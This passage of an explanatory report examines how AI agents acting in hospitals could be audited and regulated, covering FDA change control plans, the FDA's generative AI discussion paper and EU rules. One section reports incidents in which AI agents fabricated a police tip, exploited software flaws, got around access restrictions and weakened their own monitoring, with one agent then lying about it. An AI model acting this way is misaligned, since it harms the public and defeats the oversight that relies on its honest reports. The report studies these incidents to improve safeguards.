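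Neither number proves that users are careless. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. An experiment in the August post is much better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

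Auto mode, in which a model judges each action in the user's place, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Even so, their catch rate of 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

In the March tests, the model reviewer let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using auto mode to replace careful human review of high-stakes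 systems.

Some users approve programs before the agent has written them. According to Anthropic, 5% of active command-line users had set a standing rule by June 2026 that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that let the agent run anything in an interpreter such as Python, which is practically the same thing. If one of these users' logs marked a program "approved by user", an auditor could not tell from that entry whether anyone had read the program.

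People seem to pay more attention when the agent asks them to approve fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, although some rejections are probably about preferences, not safety. The hospital could therefore ask the doctor to approve a whole evening's schedule at once, with the day's total displayed. The log should record exactly which orders the doctor approved and what was on the screen. The hospital could also add a few deliberately wrong orders to the approval queue, block them from reaching the pharmacy, and measure how many the doctors catch.

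### What the 2026 incidents revealed, and when

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a form for witnesses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near the street named on the page, though the page gave none. It left the contact fields empty.

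Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days later. The police say they learned of it on October 7, while Anthropic says it told them on October 8. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip in their own records, marked as spam. The two sets of records matched, but the police had no reason to look for the tip until Anthropic told them.

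The logs were detailed enough to explain the incident. They contained the model's exact words and its instructions, which prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. A search for violations of the existing rules therefore might not have found the problem. A daily list of every form the test agents sent to outside websites would have included the tip the next morning.

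The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server or worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It has since built tools that blocked all the described cases in tests, according to Bot Mutiny. Because Anthropic already knew about those cases, the result gives little indication of how the tools would handle new ones. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

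Some of the other delays were longer. The January incident that Anthropic's first review missed came to light only in August. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, most of them from May or June. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). OpenAI may have detected some of these cases well before it disclosed them.

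Two further OpenAI cases show why it matters where the log is kept. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it, which would have misled an auditor who relied on the agent's own account.

For a hospital, an audit delayed by 72 days could only help prevent the next overdose. Anthropic now does some of its checking earlier. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

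### Access for outside assessors

In all these cases, the company that ran the agent also held the logs and chose what to publish. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, to independently investigate its four cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic says METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

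Access beyond the known incidents matters because the company's own selection may be incomplete. While gathering material for METR's outside investigation, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first review had missed. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the PyPI incident, so people without special access can check its interpretation.

The hospital could give an outside assessor similar access by providing the full list of numbered runs and letting the assessor choose which to open. The assessor would also need the pharmacy's records, the codes deposited with the outside organization, and permission to speak to the doctors who approved the orders. Patients' names could stay hidden until the assessor needed them for a particular run.

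## Approving changes in advance: the US plan for adaptive medical software

An audit reviews what an agent has already done, but a regulator has to decide whether to allow a system before anyone uses it on patients, and again whenever its maker changes it. US medical device law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combine these decisions through a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP). The FDA authorizes a device together with a list of changes that its maker may later make without a new submission. It can therefore approve some versions of the device's software before they exist, which the hospital agent would also need.

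### Why a change normally needs a new submission

Most AI-enabled devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the *predicate*. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. A third route, De Novo classification, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices.

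On all three routes, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same. The maker of a 510(k) device must file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Makers document lesser changes themselves.

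This works well enough for an infusion pump whose design changes every few years. But a company that retrains an image-reading model on new scans every three months might have to file four submissions a year, and hospitals would keep using the older version while the FDA reviewed each one.

### From discussion paper to law and guidance

The FDA proposed change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. The current version, from August 2025, has the same title. It also has the same three-part plan and the same steps for deciding whether a plan covers a change, according to a summary in Mondaq's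 *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

Section 515C allows the FDA to approve a plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A maker therefore can't get a faulty device authorized by promising to fix it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

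Under another clause, a company that wants to show its device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version the FDA originally authorized. A changed version can serve as the predicate, the device used for comparison, only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. Without this clause, a series of changes that the FDA had never examined individually could become the baseline for other companies' products.

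Section 515C applies to every kind of medical device, with or without AI. The FDA issued draft guidance for all of them, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), and put the final version on its priority list for fiscal 2026, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. That fiscal year ended on September 30, 2026, apparently without a final version. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explained that section 515C is already in force, so the maker of any device can submit a plan without waiting for the final version.

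The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized principles for adopting such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The EU's AI Act also allows for changes planned in advance.

### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists what the maker intends to change. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can verify (check against the software's specification) and validate (check against users' needs). Suitable changes include retraining a model to make it more accurate, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients who were underrepresented in the original data. All changes must keep the device within its intended use, and in general they must also keep the same *indications for use*, which state the condition and the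 patients the device is for. The FDA leaves some "wiggle room" here (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). For example, a plan might allow use with an additional compatible device.

For each change, the *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect and manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance, and update devices and inform users. The maker must set the acceptance criteria in advance and keep the test data away from the people and processes that develop the model.

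The FDA also wants the maker to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a plan allowed each version to be one percentage point less accurate than the previous one, the device could lose ten points over ten updates even though every update had passed. A comparison with the original would reveal the decline.

If a change fails its criteria, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure's cause was unrelated to the plan, such as faulty test equipment.

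The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change against the unmodified device and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Two changes that are harmless separately may cause trouble together, for instance if one makes a monitor less sensitive and the other lengthens the delay before its alarm.

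### When a plan covers a change

Once the FDA has authorized a plan, the maker checks each change against it. If the description of modifications includes the change, and the maker has followed the protocol's methods and met its criteria, the maker can release the change and document it internally. Otherwise, the ordinary rules apply, and the maker will usually need a new submission.

One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers and comes packaged with an imaging drug. Its plan lets the maker speed up detection as long as sensitivity (the share of real lesions the system finds) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it leaves unmarked) stay above a set level. The maker retrains the model as the protocol requires. The new version processes images 20% faster, and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's, so the plan covers the change.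 The maker then wants to release a version for use with a different dosing regimen for the drug. The plan doesn't include dosing changes, and a new regimen could significantly affect safety, so the maker has to file a new submission.

The FDA's other examples, all hypothetical, show where the limits lie:

| Device | Change | Does the plan cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesion software | Run on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum | Yes, because tests showed equivalent performance |
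| Skin lesion software | Use images from a heat-sensing camera | No, because the plan does not list this kind of camera |
| Intensive care monitor | Claim that a retrained model can predict a crisis before it begins | No, because the plan covers only detection |
| Ventilator software | Retrain for one group of patients, but judge the results by a different reference standard | No, because the protocol specified another standard |

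Although the intensive care monitor has improved, it still needs a new submission. Its maker planned how to test whether the model detects a crisis but not how to test a prediction, so the FDA has never reviewed the evidence for the new claim. The ventilator change was on the list and failed only the second question.

If a maker departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated and misbranded" and could seize it or ask a court to stop its sale.

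### Automatic and local changes

The description of modifications also has to state how each change will reach devices. A *manual* change needs a human action or decision before it takes effect. Software makes an *automatic* change by itself, as when a device keeps learning from new patients. A *global* change is the same on every device, while a *local* change differs between hospitals or patients, and the maker has to explain which local conditions justify it. In the ventilator example, the maker planned to retrain the model for particular sites, and only those sites would receive the update.

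The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers set "guardrails" to limit how far automatic updates can go. For instance, a monitor might adjust its alarm threshold for each ward, but only within 5% of the authorized value. The maker could test the device at both ends of that range and at several points between. If performance changed smoothly with the threshold, these tests would be good evidence about every setting in the range.

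FDA staff confirmed in the webinar that the guidance also applies to generative AI, but said it contains no recommendations specific to that technology. They advised makers to discuss plans for generative AI with the agency before submitting them.

### How many devices have a plan

So far, few AI-enabled devices have an authorized change control plan. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026, in JAMA Health Forum) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had one. These and the following figures come from *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

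The researchers also looked at what the public could learn about each plan:

| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How users will hear of changes | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The researchers worked from public documents in FDA databases. The FDA expects every plan to contain the three main parts, so a part missing from these documents was probably still in the plan. But for about one plan in six, a hospital could not learn from the documents how the maker would test an update. Of the makers that explained how they would notify users, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labeling or instructions, which a busy doctor may not reread. A third used messages in the software.

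Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that makers face unidentified barriers. One possible barrier is that a maker must file a new submission to add a plan to a device already on sale. Baumhardt regrets that the FDA will not accept a new plan through the Special 510(k), a route for changes to a company's own device. The 5.4% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 794 makers expected to make significant changes. The final guidance appeared almost two thirds of the way through the study period, so later figures may be higher.

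### A draft plan for the hospital agent

The FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the following plan is hypothetical. Suppose a company makes the agent and sells it to hospitals. The agent would probably count as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but this agent places orders itself.

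The intended use is to order drug D for adults on general wards, at a doctor's request, up to 600 mg a day. The description of modifications contains four changes:

| Change | Type | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the model with a newer version | Manual, global | 3,000 new test requests without a wrong order |
| Reword the prompt | Manual, global | The same test with different requests |
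| Connect to a new version of a hospital's pharmacy system | Manual, local | 500 test orders, including refusals and partly filled orders, all recorded correctly |
| Lower a ward's daily limit when its pharmacist marks patients as frail | Automatic, local | The mediator tested at every whole-number limit from 300 to 600 mg |

The last change has the kind of boundary the FDA suggests. The software can lower the limit to as low as 300 mg without the company's involvement, but can never raise it above 600 mg. Since there are only 301 possible limits, engineers can test the mediator at all of them.

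The acceptance criterion for the first change uses the 3/*n* rule, so a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have about a 5% chance of passing. If the company could keep trying with fresh requests, such a model would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95^10). This is a good reason for the FDA's limits on repeating a failed test.

Good models can also fail this criterion. A model with a true failure rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, would have a 45% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 tasks. The company might prefer a longer test that allows a few failures, but it would have to decide how many to allow before seeing any results.

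The test requests have to stay secret from whoever writes the prompt. If engineers rewrote the prompt to fix the failures they had seen and then retested with the same requests, a pass would show only that they had fixed those cases.

The plan also restricts the company's dealings with its model vendor. Many companies use a model that runs on the vendor's computers. If the vendor replaced that model before the company had tested the new one, the agent would be running in violation of the plan. The company would need a contract that kept the authorized version available until a replacement had passed testing. If the vendor withdrew the authorized version before then, the company would have to switch the agent off.

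### What carries over to generated programs

The plan above controls changes to the generator and the software around it. The programs the generator writes are harder to cover with such a plan, but three of the plan's features still apply to them.

The intended use can stay fixed, and software can enforce much of it. If the harness gives programs only a function for ordering drug D, no program can order anything else, whatever the doctor asks for. The company would have to file a new submission before adding another drug, because the plan lists no such change.

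Acceptance criteria can also apply to each program. The hospital's rules exist before the program does, and a solver can check a short dosing program against them in seconds. If the program fails, the harness can follow the FDA's rule for a failed change by recording the failure and refusing to run the program. When a retrained lesion model fails its tests, hospitals keep using the old one. But the agent has no earlier program for the doctor's request, so the doctor has to enter the order by hand.

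The first obstacle is that the description of modifications is supposed to list a few specific changes, but the agent writes 10,000 programs a day and nobody knows in advance what they will be. An entry such as "write whatever program the doctor's request requires" would not be specific enough. The FDA also expects labeling to describe the changes a maker has made, but describing these programs would be pointless because they would no longer exist by the time anyone read the label.

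Validation before release is the other obstacle. A company could have a pharmacist spend 250 hours every few months judging 3,000 test programs, but a pharmacist could not judge every program before it runs, because the agent writes a new one about every nine seconds. An automatic check is fast enough, but it mostly verifies that a program follows rules rather than validating it, so a program that orders the wrong dose can still pass.

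The impact assessment would become unmanageable too. Four changes give the company six pairs to consider, but one day's 10,000 programs would give it about 50 million (10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2). Most of these pairs don't matter, because each program disappears before the next one runs. But two programs for the same patient can interact through the daily total, as the two in the first section did. Nobody could assess these interactions in advance, so the company would have to rely on the mediator to control them.

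A company might try to avoid these problems by treating every program as an automatic change within boundaries. The plan would list one modification, allowing the agent to write any program in a restricted language as long as the program passes the solver's check and acts only through the mediator. This applies the FDA's suggestion about guardrails as broadly as possible, and it would provide real protection against the harms that the rules describe.

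But tests of the alarm threshold at several points in its range gave evidence about the points between them. Programs do not lie on a scale, so testing one provides little evidence about the next, as with the split-dose program. The boundary would limit the damage a program could do, but the company would still lack evidence that programs inside it usually do what the doctor asked. The FDA requires evidence of effectiveness as well as safety, so a boundary alone would probably not be enough.

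### Is a new program a change or an output?

The company could reply that each generated program is an output of the device, not a change to it. The device would consist of the generator, the harness and the mediator. The imaging system also produces a new output when it highlights lesions on a new patient's scan, but no one would call this a modification of the system. The ventilator software likewise recommends settings for each patient under a single authorization. On this view, the company would need a plan only for changes to the device itself, such as the four in the table.

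This is probably the better reading of the current rules. The regulation for 510(k) devices says that a new submission may be needed for changes in, for example, design, materials, energy source or manufacturing process. A program that runs for two seconds and disappears changes none of these. The FDA also describes a modification as something the company develops, validates and implements, and nobody at the company does this for a generated program. However, the guidance does not discuss devices that write programs, so a company could not be sure that the FDA would agree.

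The reading also depends on the program being discarded after use. Some agents save a working program and reuse it, as L3M does with its sealed programs. A fault in a saved dosing program could affect every later patient, just as a fault in a retrained model could. The same problem arises if the agent adds a note to its own prompt after the mediator refuses an order, since the note will influence every program it writes from then on. A sensible test is whether anything left over from one request alters how the device handles the next. If so, the agent has changed the device, even if nobody at the company has.

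Under this test, a code component that a model regenerates for each hospital would be a local change, and a change control plan would suit it well. The component will run many times, so the company has time to validate it, and there are few enough hospitals for someone to examine each version. A plan could also cover saved programs if the agent waited to run each one until it passed the protocol's tests.

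In the FDA's lesion example, a new dosing regimen needs a new submission. If one-off programs are treated as outputs, however, an agent could write a program with an equally new dosing schedule for a single patient without anyone having to file one. A doctor who asked for that schedule would be using ordinary medical judgment. But if the doctor had typed only "several smaller doses over the rest of the evening", the model would have chosen the schedule. The company could close this gap by stating in the intended use which schedules the agent may order and having the mediator refuse the rest.

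The choice of label is not evidence that the programs are safe and effective. The imaging system's outputs are all marks on an image, so testers can compare them with experts' marks on a large set of scans. Medical staff can also review the marks before anyone treats the patient. The agent's programs, however, vary in structure and place orders without further review. If the programs count as outputs, the FDA would have to judge the whole range of them when it first authorized the agent. It has begun to consider how to do this for generative AI, and in 2026 it asked for comments on a "competency-based" approach, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

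## Regulating medical AI whose outputs cannot be listed in advance

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no policy and sets no requirements for future submissions. The FDA leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches the paper describes. The agency included 26 questions for the public and accepted answers until October 19. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

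FDA guidance may be years away. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's 2019 paper on AI devices took years to become guidance, although the agency authorized the first change control plans in 2020. Decisions on individual devices could again show what the FDA will accept before it writes general rules.

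Makers normally test software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. In a passage that RAPS quotes, the FDA concedes that generative AI may have too wide a range of both for this to be practical. The same problem makes generated programs hard to fit into a change control plan.

### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts, with four levels: giving information, directing the user toward an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe.

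*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives the agency's examples of how risk varies. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy carries little risk, but advice about adjusting insulin carries much more, though it too is only information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank as less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

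The FDA would judge a function by its substance. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an instruction is still an instruction even if it adds "talk to your doctor" or avoids words such as "recommend". A long conversation can also begin with general information and end with a specific direction, so the FDA wants to consider how conversations realistically develop.

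In *Regulating a Moving Target*, the device regulation specialist Lenz (2026) compares the two axes to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Independence takes the place of probability, because an error is more likely to cause harm if nobody reviews it first. It is a rough substitute, because two agents that both act alone would be at the same point on the first axis even if one made a hundred times as many mistakes.

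The hospital agent sends orders to the pharmacy without anyone confirming them, so it belongs at the "acts alone" end of one axis. The doctor who typed the request probably would not count as a supervisor, because the doctor saw neither the program nor the order. The agent also belongs near the severe end of the other axis, because a painkiller overdose can kill.

If the doctor had to confirm each order, the agent would move down one level, to supervised action. The safety gain would depend on how carefully the doctor checked each order. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, so a company could reach a lower level by adding a confirmation button that prevented few errors.

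It is less clear whether the mediator should lower the agent's position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that the second axis should reflect the actual path from an output to a clinical action, including any safeguards along the way. That seems right for doses above 600 mg, which the mediator refuses. But the mediator doesn't stop a 600 mg dose for a frail patient who should have had 200 mg, so it gives no reason to rate that risk lower.

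The Chamber supports using two axes but objects that neither companies nor FDA reviewers have a consistent way to place a device on them. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples, and warns that sharp steps between categories would encourage companies to design devices around the category boundaries instead of the risk. Covington adds that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of medical device.

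### An examination followed by practice

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" evaluation of generative AI, similar to how doctors are assessed. Medical students take exams and practice under supervision, and licensed doctors are periodically reassessed, but no one tests them on every patient they will meet. The evaluation would cover the finished device as patients or doctors will use it, so good results for the underlying model alone would not be enough.

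The first stage is *benchmarking*, which means running the device through a large set of standard test cases outside the clinic. The FDA lists ten things to test, in four groups: safety, clinical proficiency, how well performance holds up under varied conditions, and, for agents only, the ability to plan and carry out tasks safely. Four of the ten are directly relevant to the hospital agent. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

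| What the FDA would test | What the hospital agent should do |
|---|---|
| Calculations, including doses by weight, unit conversions and implausible values | Question a weight of 132 kg for a patient who weighed 60 kg last month |
| Staying within scope despite planted instructions | Ignore text in a record that tells it to open another patient's file |
| Consistency across repeated runs and different wordings | Check the full total whether the doctor writes "three doses of 150 mg" or "several smaller doses" |
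| Agentic conduct, including noticing tool errors and stopping for a person before irreversible actions | Treat a failed allergy lookup as missing information, not as "no allergies" |

A device that refuses too many reasonable requests would also lose marks. Companies would set their methods and pass marks in advance. The FDA would require graders, including any language model used as a grader, to be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer. A known weakness of public test sets is that a model may have seen the answers in training. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA asks whether qualified third parties could keep test sets that developers never see.

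The second stage, *clinical confirmation*, tests the device in real or realistic use. The FDA describes five approaches, in increasing order of rigor:

- running the device on past patients' data;
- *shadow deployment*, in which it runs alongside normal care but its outputs affect nobody;
- sessions with actors who play patients;
- having clinicians judge its handling of real cases;
- a study that follows patients as they receive care.

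Not every device would need the last of these. The third stage is monitoring after the device goes on sale.

### Evidence about programs not yet written

Benchmarking treats the hospital agent's programs as a sample from its generator. Testers could submit the split-dose request 100 times and count how many of the programs check the total only once, before the loop. They would learn a good deal about that request, but less about requests nobody had thought to include. Medical training is a poor guide here, because a student who answers a question correctly will probably also answer it correctly when it is reworded, and a language model may not. This is presumably why the FDA's list includes different wordings.

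Shadow deployment would address part of this problem by testing the agent on doctors' real requests. Each doctor would type a request for the agent and then enter the orders by hand as usual. Software could compare the agent's orders with the doctor's and send only the differences to a pharmacist. If 2% of 10,000 daily requests led to different orders, pharmacists would have 200 cases to judge each day, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes each. That workload is manageable for a few weeks.

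However, shadow deployment would miss errors that build on earlier errors. The agent's orders never reach the pharmacy, so each new program reads a daily total made up of the doctors' orders. If one program mistakenly ordered 400 mg when the doctor entered 200, the next program would still read 200. To catch such errors, the testers would need to keep a separate set of records in which the agent's own orders counted toward the total. The Chamber asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment gives reliable enough evidence, and this case would be useful to include.

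Neither stage examines the program that will run for a future patient. To check that program, the company would still need the solver and the mediator, which the FDA's list does not mention by name. They would be evaluated as parts of the finished device, through its test results. This undervalues a proof about the mediator, because the proof covers every program. A company would therefore do well to submit the proof separately.

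### Where the pass mark comes from

Lenz's more basic objection is that the FDA does not discuss how to write the requirements for a generative AI device, though it acknowledges that such AI gives varied outputs and may keep changing. A device maker normally writes down what the device must do and derives the acceptance criteria for each test from those requirements. Lenz thinks the question of how to write them should arguably come before any discussion of risk or test methods.

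A machine can check whether the hospital agent follows its three rules, and the natural pass mark is no violations. The broader requirement that a program should do what the doctor asked is harder to assess. For open-ended outputs, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". It also asks whether the right comparison is sometimes the care a patient would get without the device, or the combined performance of a clinician and the device.

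Such comparisons give the company a target, but whether the agent passes can depend on which one is chosen. Suppose that doctors who enter orders by hand make a serious mistake in 0.5% of them, and that a panel with time to discuss each case makes almost none. An agent with a rate of 0.1% would do much better than the typical doctor but worse than the panel. At 10,000 orders a day, it would also place ten seriously wrong ones. The FDA has asked how companies should choose endpoints and sample sizes, so it evidently considers the question unsettled.

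The Chamber also dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It wants companies to show how well a device does specific tasks under defined conditions, including where it is unreliable. This would hardly differ from assessing competency for an agent that orders one drug, but it could differ a lot for a device that answers questions about any illness, because good scores on many topics might hide a dangerous weakness in one.

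### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

In the proposal that could matter most to companies, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. The agency describes three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for gradual declines in performance. It also asks whether other AI agents could do some of this work, and how to evaluate those agents.

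Innolitics strongly supports requiring less study before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of the model and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The firm sells help with such submissions, but its argument is somewhat persuasive for generated programs, because real requests test them better than invented ones.

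Trading review before sale for review after sale puts patients at risk while the evidence comes in. Suppose a pharmacist reviews 3,000 of the agent's programs, which takes 250 hours either way. Before sale, the programs are only tests, so mistakes harm nobody. After sale, at 100 programs a day, the review takes a month, and the agent runs 300,000 programs on real patients in that time. At a failure rate of 0.1%, about 300 of them would be faulty, and the pharmacist would see about three of those.

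Monitoring is better at catching sudden changes in the generator. Innolitics proposed rerunning tests every night to detect unannounced changes to a vendor's model. With 300 requests a night, an update that raised the failure rate to 2% would almost certainly show up the next morning. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% would be much harder to see, because the chance of at least one failure in a night would increase only from 26% to 59%.

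The trade therefore makes sense where people can correct a mistake before it does harm, but much less sense for an agent that orders drugs unsupervised. The FDA may also not offer it widely. Lenz points out that earlier guidance on other devices already allowed evidence gathered after sale to fill gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to use this option.

The FDA is trying something similar on a small scale with a pilot program called TEMPO, according to MedTech Dive. Participating companies collect data from real use while exempt from the usual authorization before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone with an AI voice agent.

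Someone also has to do the monitoring. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have urged the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but that this is "not always happening". In the hospital's case, the company and the hospital would have to share the work, because the company can rerun benchmarks but only the hospital can see what happened to the patient.

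### Files on foundation models and questions about agents

Many device makers build on a *foundation model*, a general-purpose model that another company developed. They may know little about how that company trained the model or when it will change. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily send the agency a confidential file on each model, which device makers could cite in their own submissions without seeing the contents. The file might describe the model's design, the sources of its training data, known failures in health care, and the developer's commitments to announce updates.

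The FDA already accepts such "master files" for other components. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compared the idea to the way a gel capsule maker can tell the agency what is in the capsule without telling the drug company. A file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its device was safe and effective.

The commitment to announce updates would be the most valuable part for the hospital agent. But the FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a device maker with a good contract may get the same notice without any file.

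Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports a range of options for handling updates, from a note in the company's own quality records, to a predetermined change control plan, to FDA authorization before the change. The FDA accepts that many changes to generative AI would be difficult to specify in a change control plan. Instead, the company could use its original benchmark results as a baseline and repeat the tests after each change.

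The agency has no separate scheme for agents. It asks whether they should require extra evaluation because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review. Some agents, such as those that write clinical notes or coordinate appointments, may not be medical devices. An agent that controls another device or takes clinically significant action could be a medical device, and the hospital agent's drug orders seem to count as such action.

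An agent that writes programs complicates the FDA's questions about agents that choose actions. A person could, in principle, approve each step of an ordinary agent before the next begins, but a generated program may take several steps within a second. If the FDA required a person to approve irreversible actions, the harness would have to pause the program at each order or show that person the whole schedule beforehand.

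### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market and again after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications under Article 43.

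The company could therefore include future model replacements in the hospital agent's first assessment. It has to document the technical means of keeping the system compliant, and a verified mediator would be a good example. One-off programs would probably count as outputs here too, not as modifications. An agent that saves programs for later use looks more like a system that keeps learning, so the company would have to describe in advance what the agent may save.

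None of this applies to the agent yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules for medical devices until August 2, 2028. The Act generally exempts systems already on sale before that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that launched the agent before then would have a reason to argue that a new model was not a significant change.

European medical device law also applies. Private organizations called *notified bodies* assess most devices that carry more than a low risk, and must approve later changes that could affect safety or performance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed letting a maker agree on a change control plan with its notified body in advance, much as the FDA does. The same proposal would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's product list where the high-risk rules do not apply directly. If the European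 Parliament and the Council adopt it in that form, device law will become the main source of rules on changes to the hospital agent.

### Japan and international principles

Since 2020, Japan has let device makers obtain approval for a plan of later changes. Congress put such plans into US law two years later. In 2026, Japan also drafted points for reviewers to consider when assessing devices that use generative AI.

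Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom agreed in 2023 on five principles for change plans that involve machine learning. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed for the device's whole life. These principles are not binding, and neither are those of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which also includes the EU and Japan. The five principles still make it more likely that a company could use one plan in several countries, but they help less with one-off programs, because a plan that allowed any program would not be focused or bounded.

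### Generative devices authorized so far

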